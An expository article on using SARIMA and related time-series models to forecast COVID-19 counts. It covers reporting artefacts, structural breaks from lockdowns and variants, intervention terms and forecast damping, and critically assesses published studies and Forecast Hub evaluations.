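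Adding 1 and taking logarithms still gives small counts too much weight, because a rise from 0 to 1 death then counts for slightly more than a rise from 30 to 59. *Short-term forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak in India* added 2 to every observation because the percentage error is undefined when the observed count is zero. This hardly changes the error for large counts, but it makes forecasts of small counts look better. If the forecast is 3 and the outcome is 1, adding 2 to both reduces the error from 200% to 67%.

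Count models avoid negative forecasts by assigning probabilities only to whole numbers from zero upward. The simplest is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean $\mu$. Kim, Lieberman and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction Regions for Poisson and Over-Dispersed Poisson Regression Models*, found that normal approximations to it gave less reliable intervals when the mean was small. They also found that US daily deaths varied more than a Poisson model allows, and added a parameter for the extra variation. The negative binomial distribution is a common choice for such data. Its variance is

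$$\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{k}$$

where a smaller $k$ means more variation. Without the day of 59 deaths, Hawaii's mean is 1.05 and its variance about 3.3, which gives $k=0.48$. The negative binomial then predicts no deaths on 57% of days, consistent with a median of zero, while the Poisson predicts 35%.

An analyst can forecast with a count model by letting the logarithm of the expected count depend on its past values, as Oliveira and Moral did for their country forecasts. Such a model takes longer to fit than SARIMA, but it is a much better starting point for daily deaths in a small district.

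### Remedies and what they cost

If a single day's count is faulty, the analyst can add an outlier term, a regressor equal to 1 on that day and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient absorbs that day's entire forecast error, so the 1,000-case backlog no longer affects later forecasts. But if the jump was real, the term removes the first sign of a new wave from the forecasts.

Spreading the cases back over their true dates is better but requires knowing those dates. Johns Hopkins University, whose database many forecasters used, did this for deaths where it could. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* notes that other anomalies remained in the final data.

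Seven-day averages are the most common remedy but the least suitable for SARIMA. Neighbouring averages share six of their seven days, so even averages of unrelated daily values have an autocorrelation of 6/7, or 0.86, at lag 1. An average of the last seven days also peaks about three days after the daily counts do. Averaging also makes forecasts look more accurate, because six of the seven days in tomorrow's average are already known. An error of 140 cases in tomorrow's count becomes an error of 20 in the average.

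Averaging also gains little over seasonal differencing, because differencing the average once gives exactly one seventh of the seasonal difference of the daily counts.

Weekly totals remove the weekly reporting cycle without overlapping, and they hide any backlog that stays within one week. However, they reduce 56 days of data to eight values and do not help with a backlog that runs from one week into the next. England released its missing cases on a Saturday and a Sunday, so the Sunday-to-Saturday totals used by the US Forecast Hub would have split them between two weeks.

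Dropping the newest days avoids incomplete counts but lengthens the forecast horizon. An analyst who drops three days has to forecast ten days ahead to predict cases a week from today. In the earlier example with a one-day standard deviation of 8 cases, this raises the standard deviation of the forecast error from 12.6 to 16.6. The increase may be acceptable when the alternative is a forecast that is always a quarter too low.

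One remedy is to predict the revisions. Tang and colleagues estimate the final value from the latest figures, the day of the week and the size of recent revisions. For the newest Massachusetts figures, this reduced the typical error from a factor of 13 to about 13%, although most of the gain came in the first four days. The method needs an archive of every earlier version of the data, and it became less accurate in the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22, when revision patterns changed abruptly. *Back2Future* (2021), an earlier method, uses a neural network to correct for revisions in both the input data and the values being forecast.

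Two evaluations of US forecasts suggest that reporting problems rarely change which method scores best. Lopez and colleagues flagged a day as an outlier if at least two of three detection methods agreed, and found outliers in about 3% of the weeks they examined. Excluding those weeks and the ones after them gave comparable results. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) found that forecasts affected by anomalies generally scored worse, but by similar amounts for each method. Both studies used weekly totals, which hide many reporting problems, so the effect on a daily SARIMA model is probably larger.

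### Deleting outliers with k-means

Ilu and Prasad (2023), in *Improved autoregressive integrated moving average model for COVID-19 prediction*, use k-means clustering to find outliers, not to group regions. They divide the data into six clusters, delete the records they consider wrongly classified (about 0.8%) and fit an ARIMA model to the rest. They report that accuracy rose from 93% to 97.75%.

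K-means has no correct labels, so it is unclear what counts as a wrongly classified record. Deleting records also disrupts the series' weekly lags. A sample of the data in the paper lists a different country for each date, starting with 31,709 cases in the United States on 3 January 2020, before the country had confirmed any. A model fitted to rows in that order would relate each country's count to another country's instead of to its own count from the day before.

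The reported gain is also hard to interpret. The accuracy figures are close to 100% minus the MAPE, and the paper says it forecasts cumulative cases, for which percentage errors tend to be low. RMSE fell by 85% but MAE by only 26%, which could happen if the deletion also removed the hardest cases from the test data. The paper also gives a residual sum of squares of 0.279 and an RMSE of 2.815, but if both were on the same scale, the sum would be at least the square of the RMSE, or 7.9. These results provide no good evidence that k-means improves ARIMA forecasts.

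### When reporting habits form the clusters

Reporting habits also affect attempts to group regions by their case curves. Gallagher and colleagues used principal components to summarise the weekly patterns of 200 countries. Countries differed most in how much they under-reported at weekends, and second most in how they caught up. Sudan caught up mostly on Mondays, while Japan spread the missing reports over the working week.

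Differences in how regions report cases can outweigh real differences between their epidemics. In an invented two-week example, regions A and B both have a steady 100 true cases a day, while cases in region C rise by 20% in the second week. If A and C report their weekend backlog on Mondays, and B spreads its backlog from Monday to Friday, A's daily counts can look more like C's than B's.

| Region and week | Monday | Tuesday to Friday, each | Saturday and Sunday, each | Weekly total |
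|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both weeks | 200 | 100 | 50 | 700 |
| B, both weeks | 120 | 120 | 50 | 700 |
| C, week 1 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 700 |
| C, week 2 | 240 | 120 | 60 | 840 |

Regions A and B differ by a total of 320 cases when compared date by date, but A and C differ by only 140. K-means with two groups would therefore put A with C, although A and B have the same epidemic. Using weekly totals removes the difference between A and B.

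A shared backlog can have an even stronger effect. Suppose the counts of two districts vary independently over 56 days with a standard deviation of 10, and a national authority then adds 200 old cases to both on the same day. Their correlation rises from zero to 0.88. This may be one reason neighbouring regions tend to look less alike when a national border separates them.

Incomplete data cause a similar problem for groups based on recent trends, because regions that report slowly all seem to be improving. Tang and colleagues fitted a separate model for each location because they thought differences in reporting and health-seeking behaviour made their claims and test data incomparable between locations.

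Grouping regions by reporting habits can make sense for the seasonal coefficient $\Theta$, which describes how quickly the weekly pattern changes. That pattern depends largely on how authorities test and report, so two regions with similar reporting systems could reasonably share a value of $\Theta$ even if one epidemic is growing and the other shrinking. An analyst could therefore use daily counts to group regions for $\Theta$, and weekly totals that leave out the newest, incomplete days to group them for the other parameters.

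## How lockdowns, behaviour and new variants break the forecasts

Even perfectly reported counts don't show in advance that a lockdown, a change in behaviour or a new variant is coming. A SARIMA model uses only past counts and past forecast errors, so it can only extend the trend and weekly pattern they contain.

### The shape of a long forecast

From the ninth day, the worked forecast follows a straight line with a fixed weekly pattern, so each value differs by a constant amount from the one a week earlier. If the analyst takes logarithms first, the difference is a constant percentage, and the forecast grows or declines exponentially. Neither version can produce the peak of a wave, because the trend never changes direction.

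If a region has 1,000 cases a day and cases are growing by 5% a day, the log-scale model projects 1,000 × 1.05²⁸ ≈ 3,900 cases a day after 28 days. But if restrictions take effect after one week and turn the growth into a 3% daily fall, the actual figure will be 1,000 × 1.05⁷ × 0.97²¹ ≈ 740.

| Days ahead | SARIMA on log scale | Seasonal naïve | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,407 | 1,000 | 1,407 |
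| 14 | 1,980 | 1,000 | 1,137 |
| 21 | 2,786 | 1,000 | 919 |
| 28 | 3,920 | 1,000 | 742 |

By day 28, the SARIMA forecast is more than five times the true figure. The seasonal naïve forecast, which has no trend, is only 35% too high, but it would have been about a quarter of the true figure if growth had continued.

The prediction interval doesn't cover the turn either. If the one-day errors on the log scale have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval for day 28 runs from about 1,590 to 9,680 cases. The actual count is less than half the lower limit.

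### How slowly the forecast turns

New data correct the trend only through the forecast errors. With $\theta=-0.5$ and $\Theta=-0.6$, each error changes the projected weekly growth by $(1+\theta)(1+\Theta)=0.2$ times the error. The table applies this to the example, without random noise.

| Days since the turn | Actual change per week | Change per week projected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +41% |
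| 7 | −19% | +16% |
| 14 | −19% | +1% |
| 21 | −19% | −8% |
| 28 | −19% | −13% |

After a full week of falling cases, the model still projects growth of 16% a week, and it takes another week to project a flat line. Coefficients closer to zero would make the model adjust faster, but its forecasts would also follow more of the random noise. *Short-Term Covid-19 Forecast for Latecomers* (2020), which proposes a model for countries that the pandemic reached late, warns that structural breaks may worsen forecasts for a few days. For a SARIMA model with these coefficients, the error in the trend lasts several weeks.

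The reported counts also respond late. If nine days pass between an infection and its report, as in the example at the start, a lockdown that works immediately leaves the reported trend almost unchanged for more than a week. The slow correction in the table begins only after that.

### New variants

A new variant can change the direction of an epidemic with little advance sign in the total case counts. Suppose that in one region an old variant falls by 3% a day while a new one, initially 1% of cases, grows by 10% a day.

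| Day | Old variant | New variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 14 | 646 | 38 | 684 |
| 28 | 422 | 144 | 566 |
| 42 | 275 | 548 | 823 |
| 56 | 180 | 2,080 | 2,260 |

On day 14, the total is only 5% higher than it would be if the old variant had caused every case, and daily noise would hide the difference. On day 28, the total has just stopped falling, and a SARIMA model would project further decline. Cases then quadruple within four weeks. Genetic sequencing would have shown the new variant's share rising from 1% to 25% by day 28, but a model of total counts cannot use that information.

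A test that begins after a turning point gives little evidence of whether a model can forecast one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of ARIMA, ES, GRNN and ARIMA–GRNN hybrid models*, fitted a seasonal ARIMA model with a 14-day cycle to India's second wave. They trained it on data through 13 May 2021 and tested it on 14–27 May. India's daily cases had peaked about a week before the test began, so the training data already included the turning point.

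### What a break does to coefficients and intervals

A structural break also distorts the estimates that later forecasts use. Take a series with an autocorrelation of 0.5 at lag 1 whose mean rises halfway through by two standard deviations. Each half then lies one standard deviation from the overall mean, which adds 1 to both the variance and the lag-1 covariance, measured in units of the original variance. The autocorrelation of the whole series is

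$$\frac{0.5+1}{1+1}=0.75$$

An analyst who sees this value may add a difference or an autoregressive term that neither half needs.

*Modeling the Dynamics of the COVID-19 Population in Australia* (2020) avoids mixing the phases by giving each its own growth factor. It places breaks at 27 March and 18 April 2020, and the estimated parameters changed after each one. Its forecast for 25 April to 22 May had a MAPE of only 0.20%, but this error was for cumulative cases, most of which had occurred before the test period. The training data also included a week after the second break, so the test didn't assess whether the model could predict that break.

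Prediction intervals made before the turn can be too narrow because they reflect a period of steady growth. Afterwards, they can be too wide because the large errors from the turn inflate the estimated variance. If the one-day errors in the lockdown example normally have a standard deviation of 0.05 on the log scale, a 56-day window with the turn in the middle raises the estimate to about 0.083. The intervals are then two thirds too wide, even if the new trend is steady.

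Models that forecast deaths from earlier cases can also fail when the number of deaths per case changes. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) predicts at least two breaks in this relationship in the United States, as treatment, testing and reporting improved and vaccination began. A model that assumes 0.015 deaths per reported case forecasts 60 deaths from 4,000 cases. If vaccination has lowered the ratio to 0.005, only 20 people die, and the forecast is three times the actual number even though every case count is correct. The software the paper describes can look for breaks without being given their number or dates, but it needs data from after a break to find it.

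### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a health department publishes the forecast of 3,920 daily cases and the government responds with restrictions, the count may fall to 742. The forecast then scores badly because it prompted a useful response. People may also reduce their contacts voluntarily after reading the forecast, which leaves no policy change for an analyst to add to the model later.

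Government responses to forecasts make methods harder to compare. If governments act only on alarming forecasts, those forecasts will tend to look too high afterwards, while equally mistaken low forecasts prompt no such action. A model that always projects a flat line may therefore score better than one that correctly predicts what would happen if behaviour did not change.

Publishing a separate forecast for each possible decision makes clear which decision each forecast assumes. In the example, an analyst could publish 3,920 cases for unchanged growth and 742 for restrictions that take effect after a week. The second figure requires an estimate of how much restrictions slow growth, which a SARIMA model of counts alone does not provide.

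### Shorter windows and frequent refitting

The simplest remedy is to estimate the model on recent data and refit it often. With a 28-day window, a turning point drops out of the data after four weeks, rather than eight with a 56-day window. But halving the window raises the standard error of an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5 from 0.116 to 0.164. A SARIMA model with both a first difference and a weekly seasonal difference also loses eight values, so 28 days of counts leave only 20 for estimation.

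*SynForecast* (2026) tested how the use of history affects recovery from a break. It generated 300 monthly series of 144 values from SARIMA models, then made copies with a single jump of three times the median standard deviation. Three methods forecast the last 18 values of both versions:

- The seasonal naïve forecast suffered only if the jump fell within the last season.
- Automatic exponential smoothing, which uses the full history with declining weights, lost little accuracy if the jump was at least six months old.
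- NHITS, a neural network that sees only the last 18 values, was almost unaffected by older jumps but strongly affected by jumps within those 18 values.

A short window therefore does not protect against a recent break, and gradually reducing the weight on older data can work better than cutting it off sharply. SARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_7$ also gives older data less weight, through its moving-average terms. However, the experiment changed the level of the series, whereas a lockdown mainly changes the growth rate, which takes longer to estimate.

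Refitting also cannot supply information that is not yet in the data. On the first day of a lockdown, a model refitted that morning and one refitted a month earlier both project the old trend.

### Intervention terms

The regressors that correct for a faulty day or a new reporting rule are examples of intervention terms, which can also represent a policy with a known date. For a change on day $T$, there are three common forms:

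| Term | Value | Effect on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 1 on day $T$, otherwise 0 | Raises or lowers one day's count |
| Step | 0 before $T$, 1 from then on | Multiplies all later counts by a fixed factor |
| Ramp | 0 before $T$, then 1, 2, 3 and so on | Changes the daily growth rate |

A step suits a new reporting rule, but a lockdown needs a ramp because it changes the growth rate. In the example, growth changes from +5% to −3% a day, which corresponds to a ramp coefficient of −0.079. A step would imply an immediate drop followed by growth at the old rate.

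Differencing also changes these terms. One ordinary difference turns a ramp into a step and a step into a pulse, so in a model with $d=1$ the estimate of a step effect depends mostly on what happened on a single day.

If an effect builds up gradually, the analyst can use a transfer function, which spreads it over time:

$$\frac{\omega}{1-\delta B}\,S_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the step. With $\omega=-2$ and $\delta=0.8$, the effect is −2 cases on the first day, −3.6 on the second and −4.9 on the third, and it approaches −10.

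Some evidence that such terms improve forecasts comes from outside epidemiology. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) forecast monthly shares that add up to one, using 28 forecast origins in four world regions between July 2020 and January 2021. A term for a gradual shift reduced the average error from 1.209 to 0.921. A simpler fixed effect reduced it to 0.932, so most of the gain came from including the break at all, but the gradual version gave better probability forecasts.

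These forecasts began when the break had already started. When a region locks down for the first time, the analyst has no earlier lockdown there from which to estimate the coefficient and has to take one from elsewhere.

### Lockdown and reopening in India

India imposed a national lockdown in late March 2020, extended it in four phases and then reopened in stages. *An Eye on the Future of COVID-19* forecast Indian cases and deaths over 30 days with Prophet, an open-source tool from Facebook that adds together a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. The study coded the lockdown as a holiday because people stayed at home. Its reported accuracy was 87% during the lockdown and lower after restrictions eased.

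One part of the study covers 24 March to 24 May, when the lockdown was in force every day. The lockdown variable never changes over those dates, so a model fitted only to them cannot separate the lockdown's effect from the ordinary level of cases and has no basis for predicting what reopening will do. The first relaxation in that period came on 1 May, when trains began to take migrant workers home, but the variable has only two values, so it is the same before and after that date.

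The effect of reopening also varied. *Outbreak Prediction of COVID-19 in India Using ARIMA and Prophet Model* covers four lockdowns and six reopening phases. Growth fell in the fourth and fifth reopening phases and jumped in the sixth. A variable that is 1 in lockdown and 0 otherwise would be 0 in all six phases, so it would predict the same effect in each. Official rules are also a poor guide to how people behave months later, or to how many are already immune.

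*Short-term forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak in India* used no such variable. After the reopening phases were announced, it compared ARIMA with exponential, logistic and Gompertz growth curves and made 15-day forecasts. ARIMA fitted the cumulative cases best, which is unsurprising because it can adapt to recent changes, while the other curves have fixed shapes. This close fit doesn't show that ARIMA could predict the effect of the next reopening phase.

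### Mobility and vaccination in Belo Horizonte

External regressors can measure behaviour more directly than lockdown dates do. Dias, Diniz and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting COVID-19 cases in Belo Horizonte—Brazil*, tested this in a city of about 2.5 million people. They first fitted a SARIMA model to daily cases alone. An automatic search chose SARIMA$(0,1,2)(1,0,1)_7$, with an AIC of 9,365.7. Without the two seasonal terms, the AIC was 9,661.3. The difference is large because the city did not record data at weekends.

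This model forecast 1,685 cases over four weeks, but the actual number was 2,111. That is a 20% underestimate, though the paper calls it an overestimate. The model's data run to 31 December 2021, the last day of the case series, so it is unclear which four weeks the comparison covers.

For the second set of models, Dias and colleagues used Google data on visits to four kinds of places:

1. They used Prophet to forecast visits, with a variable equal to 1 during the city's lockdowns and 0 otherwise.
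2. They added the visits to a SARIMA model of cases as an external regressor.
3. They fitted the model to 20 April 2020 to 28 February 2021 and forecast 1 to 28 March 2021.

The actual total for those 28 days was 27,666 cases.

| Mobility data | Forecast total | Error | MAE per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail and recreation | 22,822 | −17.5% | 430 |
| Grocery and pharmacy | 27,436 | −0.8% | 435 |
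| Parks | 22,712 | −17.9% | 481 |
| Transit stations | 32,245 | +16.6% | 486 |
| All four | 28,385 | +2.6% | 492 |

The grocery and pharmacy model predicted the total very closely, but not the daily counts. Its MAE of 435 is 44% of the average daily count of 988, so large errors in both directions must have cancelled out. With five models tested on one period, one may also come close to the total by luck. The grocery and pharmacy model's mobility coefficient supports this suspicion, since its estimate of 3.6 extra cases per percentage point of visits had a p-value of 0.08. Among the models with a single type of place, only the transit model had a coefficient clearly different from zero, and that model overestimated the total by 17%.

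Dias and colleagues observe that pharmacy visits peaked when cases did, and describe pharmacies as a thermometer for illness in the city. Even if this link is reliable, it would not show that visits spread the virus, because sick people buying medicine could produce the same pattern. Pharmacy visits may still help a forecast if they rise before reported cases do, but forecasting the visits two or four weeks ahead is then as hard as forecasting the epidemic.

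The test also seems to have used information from the future. The dates that define the lockdown variable include the start of Belo Horizonte's next lockdown on 5 March, after the training data ended. A forecaster working on 28 February would have had to guess that date.

More importantly, the study reports no cases-only forecast for March 2021. The cases-only test covers a period with about a thirteenth as many cases, so it can't be used for comparison. The results therefore don't show how much mobility data improved the forecasts.

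The third set of models added the cumulative number of vaccine doses. Over 56 days, a model with vaccination alone forecast 9,612 cases and one with vaccination and mobility forecast 5,771. The actual number was 5,904. Mobility data may not be the reason the second forecast was better. The two models also have different orders, and their AICs, 3,905 and 8,651 respectively, are so far apart that the models almost certainly used different training periods.

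The dates of the vaccination test are also unclear. The paper gives a start date of 4 December 2021 and an earlier end date, 31 July 2021. A 56-day test starting on 4 December would run into late January 2022, past the end of the case data.

The prediction intervals deserve little confidence. In the mobility models, the variance of the residuals was more than four times as large late in the series as early on. Their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, was between 27 and 31, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Intervals that assume normal errors with constant variance would be too narrow when cases were high and the city most needed them.

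Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) avoided external regressors in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* because the relationship between a regressor and the epidemic can change during an outbreak, and because many sources of mobility and mask-wearing data stopped in early 2022.

### Damping forecasts before a peak

Gibson and colleagues instead correct the forecast itself. They had found that statistical models repeatedly overpredicted the peaks of COVID-19 waves, because nothing in those models forces growth to end. In a compartmental model, growth slows as infections use up the supply of susceptible people. The susceptible share falls in proportion to an exponential of past infections, and the researchers apply a similar factor to the forecasts $\hat y_i$ of any other model:

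$$\tilde y_{t+k}=\hat y_{t+k}\;e^{-\theta\sum_{i=t}^{t+k}\hat y_i}$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the damping, not the moving-average coefficient used elsewhere. The factor lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the forecast cases accumulate. The table shows an invented forecast that grows by 20% a week, with $\theta=0.001$.

| Week | Original forecast | Running total | Factor | Damped forecast |
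|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 2 | 120 | 220 | 0.80 | 96 |
| 3 | 144 | 364 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 4 | 173 | 537 | 0.58 | 101 |
| 5 | 207 | 744 | 0.48 | 99 |

The damped forecast peaks in week 4, although the original model has no peak. The method chooses the $\theta$ that would have given the smallest squared error in forecasts made from earlier dates in the same region.

The researchers tested the method on hospital admissions in the 50 US states, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Guam. The COVID-19 forecasts ran from October 2020 to September 2023, with a new forecast each week for the next 1 to 28 days. For automatically chosen ARIMA models, the MAE fell as follows:

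| | COVID-19 | Influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| Main peak period | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| One week ahead | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Four weeks ahead | 12.3% | 20.9% |

The COVID-19 peak period is the first Omicron wave, from 1 January to 1 March 2022. On average, damping reduced the error by 28.9 admissions in that period and by 3.8 over the whole study, so roughly 45% of the total improvement came from nine of the 153 weekly forecasts. Damping improved the ARIMA forecasts in every state and territory.

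Damping reduced the error of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many teams, by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks. The ensemble was harder to improve than a basic ARIMA model because it was already among the best forecasts available.

The method relies on earlier waves, and $\theta$ stays at zero until the first one begins to slow, so it would not have helped in spring 2020. Damping can only lower a forecast, so it makes the error worse if a new variant starts a wave that the original model misses. Gibson and colleagues also note that a SARIMA model may handle a simple seasonal cycle better than a damped ARIMA model.

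The estimate of $\theta$ also includes the effects of restrictions and voluntary caution, which would have produced the same overprediction as a shortage of susceptible people. A useful value of $\theta$ therefore does not prove that such a shortage ended the earlier waves. If governments stop responding to waves, a value estimated from waves when they did respond may be too high.

### Using the forecast as a world without the measure

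Because these forecasts don't anticipate policy changes, analysts can use them to estimate a policy's effect. An analyst fits a model to data from before a measure, forecasts the following weeks and treats the forecast as what would have happened without the measure. The gap between actual and forecast cases is the estimated effect. *COVID-19 Patterns in Araraquara, Brazil* took this approach, fitting a SARIMA model to data from the first reported case to the day of the city's first lockdown, 21 February 2021. Feroze, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and forecasts for trends of COVID-19 in Pakistan using Bayesian models*, used another type of time series model to study the effect of lifting a lockdown.

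The gap measures the effect of a policy only under strong assumptions:

- Without the measure, the earlier trend would have continued.
- Nothing else that affects cases or their reporting changed at about the same time.
- People did not change their behaviour before the measure began because they knew it was coming.
- The analyst did not choose the delay before the expected effect by looking for the largest drop.

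The first assumption matters greatly when cases are growing. In the earlier example, the forecast for day 28 was 3,920 cases and the actual count was 742, so the restrictions appear to have prevented 81% of cases on that day. But if worried people would have stopped the growth on their own after one week, the count without restrictions would have been 1,407, and the restrictions prevented only 47%.

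Cambridge Judge Business School (2021) found that COVID-19 cases in the Indian state of Kerala from 1 to 5 September 2021 were consistently below predictions made with data up to 31 August. It attributed this largely to containment and restraint. Five days of overprediction are weak evidence for that, because the errors of neighbouring days are related and an ordinary peak would produce the same pattern. Repeating the forecast from many earlier dates on which no policy changed would show how often it misses by as much.

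### Workplace rules in Oregon

Cruz-Cano and Payne-Sturges (2025), in *Emergency temporary standards and COVID-19 trends among Oregon farmworkers*, used intervention terms within a SARIMA model instead of subtracting a separate forecast. The logic is the same, since the rest of the model stands for the course of the epidemic without the rules. Their data are seven-day averages of cases and deaths from 1 March 2020 to 27 February 2021, and they studied three sets of rules:

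| Rules | Start | Estimated effect on daily cases |
|---|---|---|
| Farmworker housing | 11 May 2020 | +9.8 (p = 0.83) |
| Farmworker transport and field sanitation | 11 May 2020 | −16.7 (p = 0.61) |
| All workplaces | 16 November 2020 | −142.4 (p < 0.0001) |

The case model is SARIMA$(1,1,0)(1,0,1)_7$ with a step variable for each set of rules. The paper calls these variables pulses, but each stays at 1 while its rules apply. For deaths, the paper used the gradual transfer function described above and found no significant effect of any rule.

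The estimate of −142 is less reliable than its p-value implies. Because the model differences the series once, each step becomes a one-day pulse, and the estimate rests mostly on one day's change. The published p-values fit this interpretation, since they correspond to standard errors of about 47 cases for housing and 33 for transport, a ratio of $\sqrt2$. The two sets of rules began together, and only the end of the transport rules in October separates them, so this is the expected ratio if each change of rules contributes one day of information.

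Because the data are seven-day averages, an unexpected fall of 142 means that one day's count was about 1,000 cases lower than the model implied. A holiday with few reports could cause this, and Thanksgiving fell ten days after the workplace rules began. Cruz-Cano and Payne-Sturges chose the delay partly by how well it fitted the data, which makes it easier to mistake such a day for a policy effect. Adding a holiday term to the model would have been a simple way to check.

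Oregon announced months in advance that it intended to issue the workplace rules and asked for public comments, so some employers may have acted before November. This would make the measured effect too small. Any other restriction introduced at the same time could make it too large.

The study cannot show whether farmworkers benefited differently from other people. Oregon did not routinely record cases by occupation, so the researchers split each county's cases by the share of agricultural workers in its population. The estimated effect for hired farmworkers, −2.4 cases a day, is therefore largely a scaled-down version of the effect for everyone. Differences between the groups reflect where they live rather than how well the rules protected them at work.

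The absence of an effect on deaths is also inconclusive, because several estimates of $\delta$ are almost exactly 1 or −1. At 1, the effect of a rule would grow forever, and near −1 it would alternate from day to day. Neither is plausible, which suggests that the data could not identify the gradual effect.

### What a policy change does to existing groups

A policy change can make regions in the same group follow different trends. If half of a group locks down, the group's summed series hides the opposite trends, and forecasts based on it will be too high for the regions under lockdown. Sharing only the moving-average coefficients $\theta$ and $\Theta$ does less damage, because each region's own counts still determine its trend. Sharing only the model orders does the least damage.

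It is difficult to regroup regions immediately after a policy change because the new trends take weeks to appear in the counts. The policy is known at once, so an analyst can split a group by current restrictions, as Aleskerov and colleagues did when forming their groups. This works best if restrictions with the same name are equally strict in practice, which they may not be.

A group of regions can also help estimate the effect of a lockdown, since one region rarely has more than a few. Suppose each region's estimate of the change in daily growth has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Pooling 20 regions reduces it to 0.45 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.8 if all 20 locked down on the same day and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Regions that acted at different times are therefore more informative, and aligning their data by days since the lockdown makes their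 responses comparable.

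## Accuracy compared with other forecasting methods

A health department choosing a forecasting method needs to know how SARIMA compares with the alternatives over several waves, but most published tests cover one wave in one country. Many also measure accuracy on cumulative counts.

### What makes a comparison believable

In a believable comparison, every method uses only the counts that were available on the forecast date. The comparison covers many dates and regions, because almost any method does well in some weeks. It also includes a simple baseline and scores the prediction intervals.

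Forecast hubs meet most of these conditions because teams submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. Most tests of SARIMA are retrospective, and the researcher chooses the test dates.

That choice can decide which method wins. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction and analysis of COVID-19 daily new cases and cumulative cases*, fitted SARIMA models with a weekly cycle and Prophet to daily cases in three countries. They trained both on 579 days and forecast December 2021:

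| MAE, daily cases | SARIMA | Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 67,382 | 50,774 |
| Brazil | 2,491 | 4,593 |
| India | 976 | 2,324 |

The paper concludes that Prophet suits countries with large fluctuations and that SARIMA overfitted the American data. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because Prophet fitted the training data more closely than SARIMA in all three countries. The Omicron variant spread rapidly in the United States during the test month, and both models missed the surge by a wide margin. A test one month earlier might have reversed the American result.

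### Why cumulative counts make errors look small

In the invented 15-day series, percentage errors were lower for cumulative totals than for daily counts, and the gap widens as the total grows. Suppose a region has recorded a million cases, 10,000 of them today. A forecast of 12,000 for today misses by 2,000, which is 20% of the daily count but only 0.2% of the cumulative total. If true cases remain at 10,000 a day for the next four weeks and the model forecasts 12,000 every day, its cumulative total will be 56,000 too high, which is still only 4.4% of the true total of 1.28 million.

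The December 2021 test shows the same effect in real data. Wang, Yan and colleagues also fitted a non-seasonal ARIMA model to cumulative cases in the United States. Its average error was 903,809 cases, or 1.9% of the 48.1 million cases recorded before the test began. The SARIMA model's average error for daily cases was 83% of the average daily count in the training period. The cumulative forecasts had an $R^2$ of 0.97 and the daily forecasts 0.38, although both models did not predict the same surge.

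### ARIMA and exponential smoothing in 187 countries

In *Evaluating data-driven methods for short-term forecasts of cumulative SARS-CoV2 cases*, Ahmad, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) compared ARIMA with exponential smoothing and two random walks in 187 countries. The random walk without drift repeats the latest total, and the one with drift adds the average daily increase since the first case. For each country, they made the first forecast 45 days after the first reported case and a new one every day until the data ended on 1 February 2021. They chose the ARIMA orders automatically, using the KPSS test and AICc, and included no seasonal terms.

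| Weeks ahead | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | Random walk with drift | Random walk without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24% | 2.37% | 4.60% | 5.69% |
| 2 | 3.96% | 4.18% | 7.89% | 9.80% |
| 3 | 5.78% | 6.06% | 10.84% | 13.38% |
| 4 | 7.65% | 7.97% | 13.54% | 16.58% |

These are average MAPEs for cumulative cases, but the last column can be used to estimate the errors relative to new cases. A random walk without drift forecasts no new cases, so its error equals the number of new cases since the forecast date. Dividing ARIMA's error by the random walk's shows that ARIMA's typical error was about 39% of new cases at one week and 46% at four weeks, much larger than the errors of 2% and 8% relative to cumulative cases.

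Both random walks are also weak baselines. One forecasts that the epidemic stops today, and the other that it returns to its average pace since the beginning, which is far too slow for a country in the middle of its largest wave. Repeating last week's new cases would have been a stronger baseline. ARIMA's lead over exponential smoothing is only about 5%, as one might expect, since the two methods are equivalent for some ARIMA orders.

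Ahmad and colleagues may have misread the sign of their errors when they write that all four methods systematically predicted too many cases. Their measure subtracts the forecast from the actual value, so a positive result means that the forecast was too low. Their claim can't be right for the random walk without drift, which can exceed the true total only if authorities withdraw cases. They did not score any prediction intervals. The study is good early evidence that ARIMA and exponential smoothing were about equally accurate, but it provides little evidence on whether either was accurate enough to use.

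### Statistical and compartmental models in the Forecast Hub

The main evaluation of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, avoids most of these problems. It compares 28 models that forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The baseline's median forecast is the previous week's number of deaths, with intervals based on past weekly changes.

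The table shows a selection of the results. The relative WIS adjusts for how hard each team's weeks and states were to forecast. The baseline scores 1 by definition.

| Model | Type | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | Combined forecasts | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Compartmental | 0.63 | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 | 84% |
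| CMU-TimeSeries | Autoregressive | 0.78 | 77% |
| IHME-SEIR | Compartmental | 0.79 | 59% |
| CEID-Walk | Random walk | 1.00 | 78% |
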